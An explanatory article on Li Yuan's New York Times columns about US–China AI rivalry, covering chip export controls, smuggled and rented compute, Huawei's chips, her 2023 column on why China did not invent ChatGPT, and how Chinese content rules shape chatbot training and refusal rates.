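# Li Yuan on US–China AI competition and chip export controls

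## Li Yuan, her column and the Chinese technology industry she writes about

Li Yuan (Yuan is her surname) is a journalist who writes The New New World, a New York Times column on technology, business and politics in China and across Asia. One of its recurring subjects is the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). Yuan has covered China's drive to make its own computer chips under US export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. She has also written about the arrival in November 2022 of ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, and the rise in early 2025 of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI model performed about as well as the best American ones.

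### Career and podcast

Yuan began at Xinhua, China's state news agency, where she edited international news in Beijing and reported from Afghanistan, Thailand and Laos, according to her Aspen Institute biography. In 2004 she joined The Wall Street Journal in New York to cover the American telecoms industry, and in 2008 she moved to Beijing to run the Journal's Chinese-language website. From 2015 she wrote a weekly Journal column, China Circuit.

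The Times hired her in April 2018 as its first Asia technology columnist, and she started that May. Roush (2018), in *NY Times hires WSJ's Yuan as Asia tech columnist*, reprinted the announcement, in which two Times editors listed her earlier subjects: apps popular in rural China, unstaffed shops, sexual harassment in the technology industry, online censorship, and Beijing's push for direct stakes in technology companies. She was therefore already writing about the state's hold on private technology firms more than two years before the government openly moved against them.

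In May 2022, Yuan and other Chinese journalists at Western news organisations founded Bu Mingbai ("I don't understand"), a Chinese-language podcast that she hosts. It aims to offer uncensored interviews with experts and ordinary Chinese people about current affairs, according to ChinaFile's *Bu Mingbai Podcast* (2023). The Chinese authorities blocked it from the second episode on. Yuan told Goldkorn, in *After the protests, a glimmer of hope*, that she started it because she was angry and depressed during Shanghai's COVID-19 lockdown that spring, and because hardly any decent Chinese publications remained.

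The podcast also lets Yuan ask a guest far more questions than her column does, and skip the background. Most Chinese listeners already know a party slogan such as the "Three Represents", which takes 100 or 200 words to explain in English. Pod Engine's *不明白播客* reproduces a statement in which the founders call the show a personal project that does not represent their employers. What Yuan or a guest argues on the show is therefore not Times journalism, even where the subject overlaps with a column.

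### A column in the news pages

Yuan's column belongs to the Times newsroom, which is separate from the paper's Opinion section. Opinion has its own editor, columnists and headline typeface. Kathleen Kingsbury, the editor of Opinion, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost Persuaded* (2026) that the two "do not coordinate editorially". The editors who announced Yuan's hiring ran the business and technology desks, and they placed her in Business Day, the paper's business section. The Japan Times also presents her work as news. *Li Yuan*, its index of the columns it has reprinted, lists them under headings such as Business and Asia Pacific.

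A column in the news pages still differs from a news report. Byron Calame, who examined the Times's work on behalf of readers as its public editor in the 2000s, described columns and reviews as "the only places in the news pages where personal opinion is permitted", in a passage that NYU Journalism quotes. He wrote that long before Yuan joined the paper, but it fits her work. She may make a contentious claim herself, while a reporter would usually attribute it to an expert and add a reply from an official.

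Attribution helps readers distinguish Li's judgements from other people's. In January 2022 she wrote about the government's campaign against internet companies. According to the summary in The Japan Times, the crackdown "is killing the entrepreneurial drive that made China a tech power". This claim is attributed to nobody else, so it is the column's own, though an editor may have worded the summary. Her February 2025 column, on President Xi Jinping's sudden warmth towards business, reports that executives were eager for a fresh start but wary of meddling, and adds her own verdict that they had "good reasons to worry". *Why China didn't invent ChatGPT* (2023) is a reprint in The Straits Times of her column on the chatbot. In its subtitle, technology entrepreneurs ask whether China has become less friendly to innovation, but the opening account of China's lost momentum has no source other than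 Li.

Her columns draw on what people say in interviews and online. The hiring announcement described her as "deeply sourced" in the region's technology industry. She told Goldkorn that she tries to speak to as many people as possible and spends all her waking hours reading Chinese social media. In *Li Yuan on China's Crisis of Confidence* (Kurosawa, 2024), she said she tracks buzzwords such as "run", meaning to leave China for good, and "lie flat", meaning to stop striving.

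This method works well for finding out whether founders still want to start companies or whether engineers plan to emigrate. It is much less reliable for judging how good a Chinese chip is, since a pessimistic investor may be wrong about the engineering and an optimistic one may be promoting an investment. Yuan said in late 2022 that interviewing people in China had grown difficult since 2019, and more so since the pandemic. Those who still speak to an American newspaper may be unhappier with the government than their colleagues are. Yuan acknowledged the problem when she described a change of mood among the young people she had interviewed about that year's protests against lockdowns, adding that her impression was "not scientific".

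Outside the column, she is sometimes reluctant to state her views and sometimes blunt. When Goldkorn asked what she was hopeful for, she said that as a journalist she would rather not discuss that, and instead told him what the protesters wanted. In March 2024, she told Kurosawa that Westerners wrongly think the Chinese government is strategic. In her view, unchecked power, rather than special foresight, lets it build high-speed railways and other expensive projects. She also said that the Chinese economy would keep slumping, that many professionals might want to leave, and that the United States should not base policy on "blown-up fear".

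Both opinions are relevant to how she sees the AI contest. She thinks Beijing has power without much strategy, so she will probably be slow to credit a state plan when a Chinese company succeeds. She also warned against exaggerated fear ten months before DeepSeek persuaded many Americans that the fear was reasonable. But she was speaking of the whole economy, and a country can have excellent AI laboratories even while its house prices are falling.

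### The 2017 plan and the years of optimism

Beijing made AI a national priority in 2017 with its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China "the world's premier artificial intelligence innovation centre" by 2030, in the words of the South China Morning Post's *Beijing must harness AI to boost China's image on the 'global stage'*.

The plan worked largely by redirecting money and officials that the state already had. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a history of the policy from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces the government's venture capital funds back to 2005. Between 2013 and 2018 the authorities created an average of 238 a year. After 2017 they directed these funds to AI, including in inland regions that private investors had ignored. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the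 effort from Beijing, while provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies and competed for companies by offering subsidies and research parks.

Private and foreign investors joined in. Chinese start-ups received 11 percent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2016 and 48 percent in 2017, when American start-ups received 38 percent. Regulators mostly did not intervene, because the leadership believed China was behind and had to hurry.

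Most of the AI systems in question did a single job. Chinese leaders thought of the technology as a set of applications, such as recognising faces for surveillance, recognising speech or automating factories, and did not yet see what generative AI, which produces text and images, would become. Chinese companies did very well in the older applications, and regulation and censorship sheltered them at home by keeping out their main Western competitors.

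Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor, turned this into a general argument in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Roach, in *Stephen Roach thinks China is poorly positioned to capitalise on recent advances*, recalled Lee making the case to a class at Yale in late 2019. Lee argued that America led in discovery, meaning expertise in the algorithms, while China led in implementation, meaning applications built on very large amounts of data, and that China's advantage was about to outweigh America's. The argument holds only if the big discoveries have already happened, or at least spread quickly enough for everyone to use them. If there is another and its discoverers keep the details secret, the country that is best at applications has to wait or work it out independently.

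Some people doubted the data half of the case at the time. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar who translates Chinese writing on AI, discussed with McKinsey the common belief that data is the new oil and that the most populous country must have the most of it. He thought there was "a lot to deconstruct" in that. One difficulty is that data that is useful for one purpose can be useless for another. Payment records from hundreds of millions of shoppers help a company recommend goods or spot fraud, but do very little to help a program write an essay.

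Yuan's ChatGPT column begins with the strengths that optimists see in China: abundant data, hungry entrepreneurs, skilled scientists and supportive policies. Lee had been a source of ideas about China for her, and the Times editors who hired her cited him among those who considered her the best technology columnist in Asia.

### The tech crackdown

In late 2020 the Chinese government began what is usually called the tech crackdown, a campaign of fines, investigations and new rules against private internet companies. Its best-known target was Ant Group, the financial company behind the payment app Alipay and an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's regulators in a speech at a financial conference that October. Within weeks, the authorities halted Ant's first sale of shares to the public at the last minute. War on the Rocks, an American publication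 on defence and foreign policy, puts the cancelled sale at $37 billion. Regulators later fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices.

Regulators also opened a cybersecurity investigation into Didi, the ride-hailing company, immediately after it listed its shares in the United States. State bodies took board seats at some technology firms, and the government nearly destroyed the for-profit tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars.

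Singer and Sheehan attribute the timing to confidence. The economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, Chinese firms dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the party believed that China had matched or even passed the United States in key areas of AI, so tighter control seemed an acceptable risk. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also wrote rules for algorithms in these years. Regulations of March 2022 required companies whose software recommends news or videos to promote "positive energy", a demand too vague to enforce. The regulator started a register of algorithms, which it later adapted for generative AI.

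Those rules applied to AI directly, while the Ant affair affected it indirectly, through investment and people's willingness to take risks. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, the giants of the Chinese internet, were also large investors in AI. Founders who had watched Ma's fall had reason to wonder how big a company could safely grow, and investors had reason to wonder whether they would ever be able to sell their shares. Yuan described this damage, which is harder to measure than a fine, in January 2022.

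The pressure then eased. ChatGPT showed that Chinese AI had fallen behind, the economy grew only 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment was 21.3 percent by June 2023. When the internet regulator proposed in April 2023 that developers guarantee that everything their systems learned from or produced was true and accurate, Chinese scholars and companies objected, and the final rules that July were milder. Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong.

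If they are right, the effect of party rule on AI depends a good deal on the year. Yuan's January 2022 column appeared when the policy was near its harshest, and her February 2025 column followed two years of relaxation. Officials can withdraw a rule quickly, but the executives in the later column were still wary after years of official disfavor, an effect the cycle leaves out. How much of the harm outlasts the policy is disputed, and interviews with businesspeople are among the few ways to find out.

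### Chips, models and the questions she returns to

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time, as AI models require. Compute is the total processing power available to train or run models, so it depends on how many chips a company has and how good they are.

Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the output better fits the data. Inference is running the finished model for users. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular service must answer millions of people all day, so a chip shortage can hurt a company that has already built a good model.

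A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Others can adapt such a model without paying for the original training, so a Chinese province or a small firm can build on DeepSeek's work.

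Yuan's columns on AI return to three questions. The first is whether China can make the advanced chips that Washington will not let it buy, and whether the American controls hold Chinese companies back or drive them to build their own. The second is whether China is catching up with the United States in AI. The third is whether one-party rule helps, because it can direct money and talent towards a goal, or frightens off the people needed to reach it.

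## Chip self-reliance and American export controls

Yuan has written about China's dependence on foreign chips since her first Times column, in June 2018. That column and two later ones, from May 2019 and August 2022, predate the American controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022. They describe Beijing's attempts to reduce that dependence, which Washington later exploited.

### Yuan's columns on chips

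In April 2018 the US government barred ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker with 75,000 employees, from doing business with American suppliers. ZTE had violated US sanctions, and the ban nearly destroyed it. It survived by agreeing to pay a $1 billion fine and admit American monitors. In *Near-Collapse of ZTE May Be China's Sputnik Moment* (2018), Yuan compared the shock to the Soviet satellite launch of 1957, which showed Americans how far behind they were. She wrote that China had built its technology boom largely on Western technology.

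Much of the column is about why so few people had noticed. Dong Jielin, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Yuan that propaganda had drowned out rational voices. Yuan added that foreign investors had joined in the praise, and that admirers of China's patent filings had not checked whether the patents were any good. The country still imported 90 percent of its semiconductor components, 18 years after the government had made the industry a priority. Venture capitalists had preferred start-ups that could go public quickly.

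Investors became more interested in chip start-ups within weeks of the ZTE ban. Albert Liu, who ran the chip start-up Kneron, said that one in four investors used to show interest in his company, but nine in ten of the 50 he met that May did. Yuan expected ZTE's troubles to "only spur Chinese leaders to push ahead".

She took this further a year later, when Washington restricted American technology sales to Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker. In *As Huawei Loses Google …* (2019), she wrote that American pressure would speed up a separation that Chinese censorship had begun, and that Chinese people might end up using only Chinese devices running on Chinese chips and software. But she also wrote that Washington might relent, as it had with ZTE, and that Huawei had already developed its own chips and said it had stockpiled equipment.

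Her fullest treatment of the subject, *Xi Jinping's Vision for Tech Self-Reliance in China Runs Into Reality* (August 2022), began with a series of corruption investigations. The targets included the former chairman of the memory-chip maker YMTC and the head of the Big Fund, a state investment fund that had raised nearly $50 billion for chip projects since 2014. She read the purge as a public admission that pouring money into projects had not worked.

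Yuan's explanation starts with Xi's admiration for the state programmes of the 1960s and 1970s that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. Xi sees them as a model for catching up, and since 2019 he has promoted a "new whole nation system" that would combine government command with market forces. Yuan argued that the chip industry does not resemble a weapons programme. American companies specialise in design, Taiwanese and South Korean ones in manufacturing, Dutch ones in equipment, and Chinese ones in assembly, packaging and testing, and each region spent decades building its skills. Liu Yadong, a former editor of China's official science newspaper, said that the whole nation system had produced Olympic medals and atomic bombs but was "not fit for building semiconductor chips".

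Yuan reported that people in the industry said Chinese chip makers had progressed more in the previous five years than in the decade before. Sales grew 30.6 percent in 2020 to $39.8 billion. Most of the progress was in simpler products, however, and she thought the remaining gaps could take years or even decades to close. More than 58,000 firms registered as chip-related businesses in the first ten months of 2020, including fashion and construction companies that wanted cheap land and easy money. At least six projects that had advertised investments of $1 billion failed.

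Yuan's argument is weakest on Xi's motives. Her statement that it was "not hard to imagine" Beijing finding the results underwhelming is a reasonable guess. Her argument about supply chains is stronger, but it mainly concerns whether China can lead the world in chips. A government that only wants enough processors for its own AI companies can accept worse products and higher costs. An opinion essay in The New York Times, by another writer, made a similar distinction. It argued that state science might save China from paralysis if it lost foreign technology, but would help less where price and volume are vital. AI needs chips in very large volumes, so Yuan's doubts still apply.

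### How the controls changed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. From October 2022, companies needed a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, and BIS's default was to refuse. BIS also restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips. The chip rules limit the compute that Chinese companies can buy now, while the equipment rules make it harder for Huawei and others to make substitutes. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls also apply to many chips that foreign companies make with American technology. This is essential because Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs its chips but relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them.

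The first version of the export controls restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of their links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China models with slower links. In October 2023 the Biden administration changed the limits to cover those models too. ChatGPT had appeared between the two versions, and a Worldcrunch article linked the stricter rules to a year of very rapid AI research. Nvidia responded with another model for China, the H20, which calculated much more slowly than its best chips but had fast memory.

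In April 2025 the Trump administration also restricted the H20. Columns in the Taipei Times (2025) described the chip as a possible bargaining point in the tariff dispute and by July reported that Alibaba and Tencent were testing alternatives from Huawei. That summer the administration reversed the decision and approved H20 licences. According to Rhodium Group, a research firm, Biden's officials had set a fixed ceiling on what China could buy, regardless of what Chinese companies could make. Trump's officials argued that Huawei would take the whole Chinese market once its products passed that ceiling, so the ceiling should rise as Huawei improved.

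After the H20 could be sold in China again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials urged companies to avoid it.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a much better processor, to approved Chinese buyers. BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, and the government was to receive 25 percent of the revenue. In a Times guest essay, *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance*, Buchanan and Pottinger attacked the decision, arguing that it served Beijing's ambitions.

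Very few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. A commentary from Brookings, an American think tank, noted that Nvidia had not sold any to Chinese companies by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected. In July, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2026).

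In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. But the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). They are good evidence of how far Washington had relaxed its policy, but not of how much compute China gained.

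### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies obtained far more American compute by other routes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. That is roughly a third of the country's AI compute, according to the commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company involved in at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments, diverted processors to China.

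Renting chips abroad was simpler than smuggling them. A company in Beijing can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there on Nvidia chips and download the result without any chip crossing the Chinese border. The same commentary cites research from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that such remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute. The estimates for smuggling and renting come from different organisations, so adding them together could give a misleading total.

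BIS restricted Chinese companies' access to rented compute in November 2026, during a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American customers.

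BIS defines "significant" by total processing performance, a chip's peak calculating speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The threshold is 12 million. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than a company would use to train a frontier model. The rule adds together data centres that function as one, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between them.

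The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. The commentary on the "China syndrome" objects that the rule covers the sale of hardware but not its rental, and relies on what exporters know about a data centre's customers. A bill to let BIS license remote access directly passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not yet passed it.

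Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China, according to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, a digest of recent reporting (Parekh, 2026). Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. By early December 2026, both governments were therefore pushing Chinese AI companies towards domestic suppliers, above all Huawei.

### Huawei against Nvidia

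Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, but they are weaker. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, put Nvidia's advantage at about four times in 2025 and projected 26 times for 2027. *China's Plan for Winning the AI Race Hinges on the Token Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the best American and Chinese chips at about five times in late 2025 and projects 17 times by the second half of 2027. Both sources project a growing gap, though their forecasts depend on both sides delivering future products on schedule.

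A company can make up for weak processors by connecting more of them. The computer engineer Rakesh Kumar, writing in Fortune (2025), noted that Huawei had announced clusters more powerful than any Nvidia system, although their chips were not the most advanced. China is very good at packaging chips and linking them together, and Kumar argued that it also has lower costs for energy, engineering and infrastructure. This approach does address the performance gap, but if one American chip does the work of five Chinese ones, China needs to make five times as many to keep level, and it makes very few.

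Tobin (2026) reports in *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough*, a Times news article, that Chinese companies bought 90 percent of their chips from abroad in 2014. China has since spent more than $150 billion on the industry. Yet Tobin reported that it would produce only 2 percent of the world's AI chips in 2026, and that foreign chip makers would produce 70 times as much memory storage as China. Parekh reports that Nvidia's chips deliver more than 25 times as much AI compute as Huawei's this year, taking both performance and volume into account.

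The chip shortage hurts training most. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results for weeks, so slow links or frequent faults can hold up the whole job. Inference is easier to divide, since separate groups of chips can answer different users. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, judged the shortage the main threat to China's AI goals and found that Chinese developers still relied on American chips, especially for training. For example, Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were vital for training Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in 2026, according to reporting that Parekh summarises. Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, has since dropped a planned $150 million deal to rent newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

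Huawei's chips are better suited to inference, but memory is a problem there too. To produce each word, a model has to read its parameters from memory, so a processor with slow or scarce memory is idle much of the time. China's memory shortage therefore limits how many people its companies can serve.

### Whether the controls work

Those who think the controls work point to these numbers. Asia Times (2026) published an argument that China cannot match American chip production in large part because of the controls on chipmaking equipment. The size of that effect is hard to verify. Yuan described a gap of years or decades in August 2022, two months before the main controls began, so some of today's shortfall would exist without them. The controls on finished chips had a more direct effect because they cut off products in high demand among Chinese companies, as the smuggling and the requests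 for 3.4 million chips show.

Critics reply that Chinese AI models have stayed close to American ones despite the controls. Parekh cites an estimate by DeepSeek researchers that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind in October 2026. If that is right, four years of restrictions have achieved little. The estimate is much weaker evidence that China can do without American chips, because Chinese developers were smuggling and renting them throughout. They also trained their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. If the November rule holds, the next generation of Chinese models will be a better test of whether China can do without American chips.

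The other claim is that the controls speed up China's replacement of foreign chips. Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business publication, reported that the controls had spurred Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon to step up development. Another Brookings commentary recommended selling China highly capable chips, though not the best, to reduce China's incentive to build its own. It warned that otherwise countries outside the United States might build their AI entirely on Huawei's products. The controls have also hurt American suppliers, and the Asia Society argued that they would cripple US makers of chipmaking equipment, who had long dominated that business.

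Beijing's policy is much older than the controls, however. Borst notes in *The Economic Costs of China's Self-Reliance Drive* that the Communist Party had pursued homegrown technology for decades before Xi accelerated the effort. The Asia Times argument is that Chinese companies will buy every domestic chip they can get and then buy American ones as well, so selling them the H200 would not slow substitution. Beijing's resistance to the H200 supports the first half of that argument. If China's government turns away a better American chip, the scarcity of American chips is no longer the only thing protecting Huawei's market.

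Both claims can be true. American pressure gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and investors a reason to fund its competitors, but the equipment controls then limited how many chips Huawei and those competitors could make. Kumar and the Brookings writers are more persuasive about the incentive, while McGuire and the Asia Times writer are more persuasive about the result so far. They disagree mostly about whether China will eventually learn to make the restricted equipment itself, and whether an American lead of several years in the meantime is worth losing the Chinese market.

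Yuan does not say in her three columns whether Washington should restrict chip sales, and her factual claims partly support each side. In 2018 and 2019 she expected American pressure to hasten China's self-reliance, and Albert Liu's crowded investor meetings are early evidence that it did. In 2022 she doubted that the state could turn that urgency into advanced chips, and the production figures for 2026 support her doubt. But she drew her examples of failure in that column from state-backed investors and the companies they funded, and did not mention Huawei, which four years later is at the centre of China's AI effort.

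## Why China did not invent ChatGPT: the 2023 column

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and The New York Times published Yuan's column "Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT" on 17 February 2023. She wrote that a few years earlier China had been "on track to challenge" American dominance in AI because it had data, entrepreneurs, scientists and helpful policies, and it filed more AI patents than any other country. She added that its technology entrepreneurs were now "shocked and demoralised".

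Yuan took her question from those entrepreneurs. In The Straits Times reprint, they ask why nobody in China invented ChatGPT, and whether censorship, geopolitical tensions and the government's growing control of private companies have made the country less friendly to innovation. Technology companies and investors also blamed themselves for chasing quick profits, according to Eric Hernández's Spanish-language summary of the column (2023).

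The main expert Yuan cites is Xu Chenggang, a researcher at Stanford University. He argued that an important technology is inseparable from the system in which it develops, and that innovation happens when people pursue their own interests and think freely.

### Did China have a lead to lose?

The column describes a reversal, which needs explaining only if China really had been close to overtaking the United States. Yuan leaves some doubt about that, since she also wrote that China lagged far behind "despite the hype". Patent filings are poor evidence of a lead, as she had pointed out in 2018. Hernández reports that the 2023 column cited Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, which showed that Chinese AI patents were cited less often on average than American ones in 2020 and 2021. The index also showed that American AI companies received far more private investment than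 Chinese ones.

Jeffrey Ding already thought in July 2019 that China's AI abilities were exaggerated, according to Vanian's *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He had also questioned the idea that China's population gave it a data advantage. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), Ding added that many Western observers had read China's 2017 plan, which made AI a national priority, as proof that the country was a leader.

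Ding had also examined 26 large Chinese models for GovAI's *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*. He said that Chinese labs took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He found nothing in the sample like InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of using people's feedback to improve a model's answers, which he considered the main advance between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise argued in Foreign Affairs that Chinese AI lagged behind and relied heavily on American research.

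A World Economic Forum article (2025) is more favourable, reporting that by 2022 China was filing four times as many AI patents as the United States and closing the gap in top-tier research. The patent figure has the usual weakness, but the research is better evidence because a country with many good researchers can adopt a foreign discovery quickly. China was strong in older applications such as facial recognition, but it probably never led in language models. It was close enough to imitate American work in that field but not to do it first.

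### Control, geopolitics and short horizons

In Hernández's summary, Yuan's history of state control begins in the 1990s, when officials left internet companies alone because they did not understand the internet. By the 2010s, some Chinese products, such as the messaging app WeChat and the payment service Alipay, were outperforming American ones. Yuan presented the tech crackdown that followed as an effort to stop any company or entrepreneur from rivalling the Communist Party's influence.

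A crackdown like this does the most harm to risky projects. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a one in ten chance of earning $2 billion. Its average return is $200 million, so it is worth trying. If investors expect the government to step in before the company earns more than $500 million, the average return falls to $50 million, which is less than the project costs. A shopping app that is almost certain to turn $100 million into $150 million remains a good investment. A chatbot that needs years of research is much more like the risky project than the shopping app.

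Yuan's account of the mood has some independent support. James Wang, a venture capitalist, said in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* that morale was low during the crackdown and that leading Chinese entrepreneurs and researchers had largely preferred to move to the United States.

Yuan also doubted that state research could fill the gap. She cited MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, on the authorities' attempts to direct every step of innovation. One of her examples was Wu Dao, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its admirers called it the largest in the world, but it made little progress. Ding agreed, saying that Wu Dao 2.0's developers released no paper or public interface and that people soon stopped talking about it.

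Her other example, the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory, is less convincing. Yuan treated it as a case of politics intruding on research. But Baidu, China's main search company, trained versions of its Ernie 3.0 language model on hardware that included Pengcheng's cluster of Huawei processors, according to The China Project's *ChatGPT and China* (2023). The laboratory therefore helped at least one private company in the field Yuan was writing about.

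Geopolitical tension separated Chinese developers from American products and parts. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so people there used it through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Some of the algorithms were secret, and Chinese companies needed chips as well as time to work them out. ChatGPT's training used 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors, according to The China Project, and the American export controls of October 2022 covered the A100.

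The companies' own explanation, that they had chased quick profits, fits what Ding found. He said that the best Chinese corporate labs, such as those at Alibaba and Tencent, had to meet revenue targets, while OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, could spend years on work with no obvious product. The Chinese labs could justify building something like GPT-3 only after OpenAI had shown that it worked. Some of this caution may have come from the crackdown, but revenue targets are also common at companies that face no such pressure from a government.

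### A chatbot under Chinese content rules

Censorship is the cause most specific to chatbots. A search engine or social network can delete a forbidden page, but a language model generates new text in response to questions its developers cannot predict. Hernández's summary includes a joke then circulating in China that machines have to learn both how to speak and how not to. It also mentions that the language-learning app Duolingo disappeared from Chinese app stores for almost a year over its content.

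Two weeks before the column, a company in Hangzhou launched ChatYuan, an early Chinese rival to ChatGPT (the name is unrelated to the columnist). It lasted six days, according to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023). Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 with recorded demonstrations and admitted that it "isn't perfect". Baidu's shares fell 10 percent before recovering, Semafor reported.

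A developer such as Baidu first has to choose the text its model will learn from. More text usually makes a better model, but good Chinese text is scarce. A Chinese commentary published by ChinaTalk cited a Peking University professor's figures for 2021, which put English at 60.4 percent of the content on the ten million top-ranked websites and Chinese at 1.4 percent. Censorship is one reason for the shortage. The commentary also blamed Chinese platforms for restricting access to their content to keep users and advertising to themselves.

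The China Project warned that a model trained without any forbidden material might respond unpredictably when users ask about it. It suggested that developers could train on uncensored text and correct the model's behaviour afterwards.

They can do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. American companies use it to discourage racist or dangerous replies. Chinese companies also have to teach the model to avoid political subjects, which takes engineers away from improving it in other ways. Because this training is never perfect, developers add a filter that searches questions and answers for forbidden words. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu describes systems that make the user restart the conversation when such a word appears.

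The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) made these expectations binding from 15 August that year. Services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and produce nothing that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. If a service produces illegal content, its provider must stop the output, retrain the model and report the matter.

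DW's *China* (2023) reported that Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August, five and a half months after its launch. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* blames heavy regulation for China's late start. Ernie also made factual errors. Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie* found them in March in the version available to invited users, though that version wrote good Chinese and avoided political questions.

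The rules have since become much more precise. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that Baidu helped draft, bars developers from using any data source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Its testing guidance calls for a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly, and 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The guidance also calls for 500 questions that the model should answer, some about China's political system and history, so a model that refuses everything would not pass.

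### What censorship costs a model

Pan and Xu measured the result in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). (This Xu is Xu Xu of Princeton University, not Yuan's source.) They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, Ernie Bot refused 32 percent of the time and Baichuan, another Chinese model, 60 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

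The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so a general lack of ability cannot explain the refusals. ChatGLM, a Chinese model from before the 2023 rules took effect, refused only 10 percent of the time. This suggests that the rules contributed to the refusals, although the researchers stress that their study does not prove it.

In early 2024, Yu tested four Chinese chatbots, including Baichuan. The best came close to ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. The question of whether China has the rule of law did trigger it. The version of Alibaba's model on a Chinese platform responded with nonsense about "tomato trade", while the less restricted version on an international site gave a sensible answer.

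In the South China Morning Post's *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, Marianne Lu, then a Stanford undergraduate, argued that censorship is a problem only for public chatbots. Huawei's model for coal mines checks camera feeds for faults, so its output contains no opinions to censor. The Interim Measures do exempt systems that companies develop and use without offering them to the public. They are also more tolerant of immature services than the April draft was, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023).

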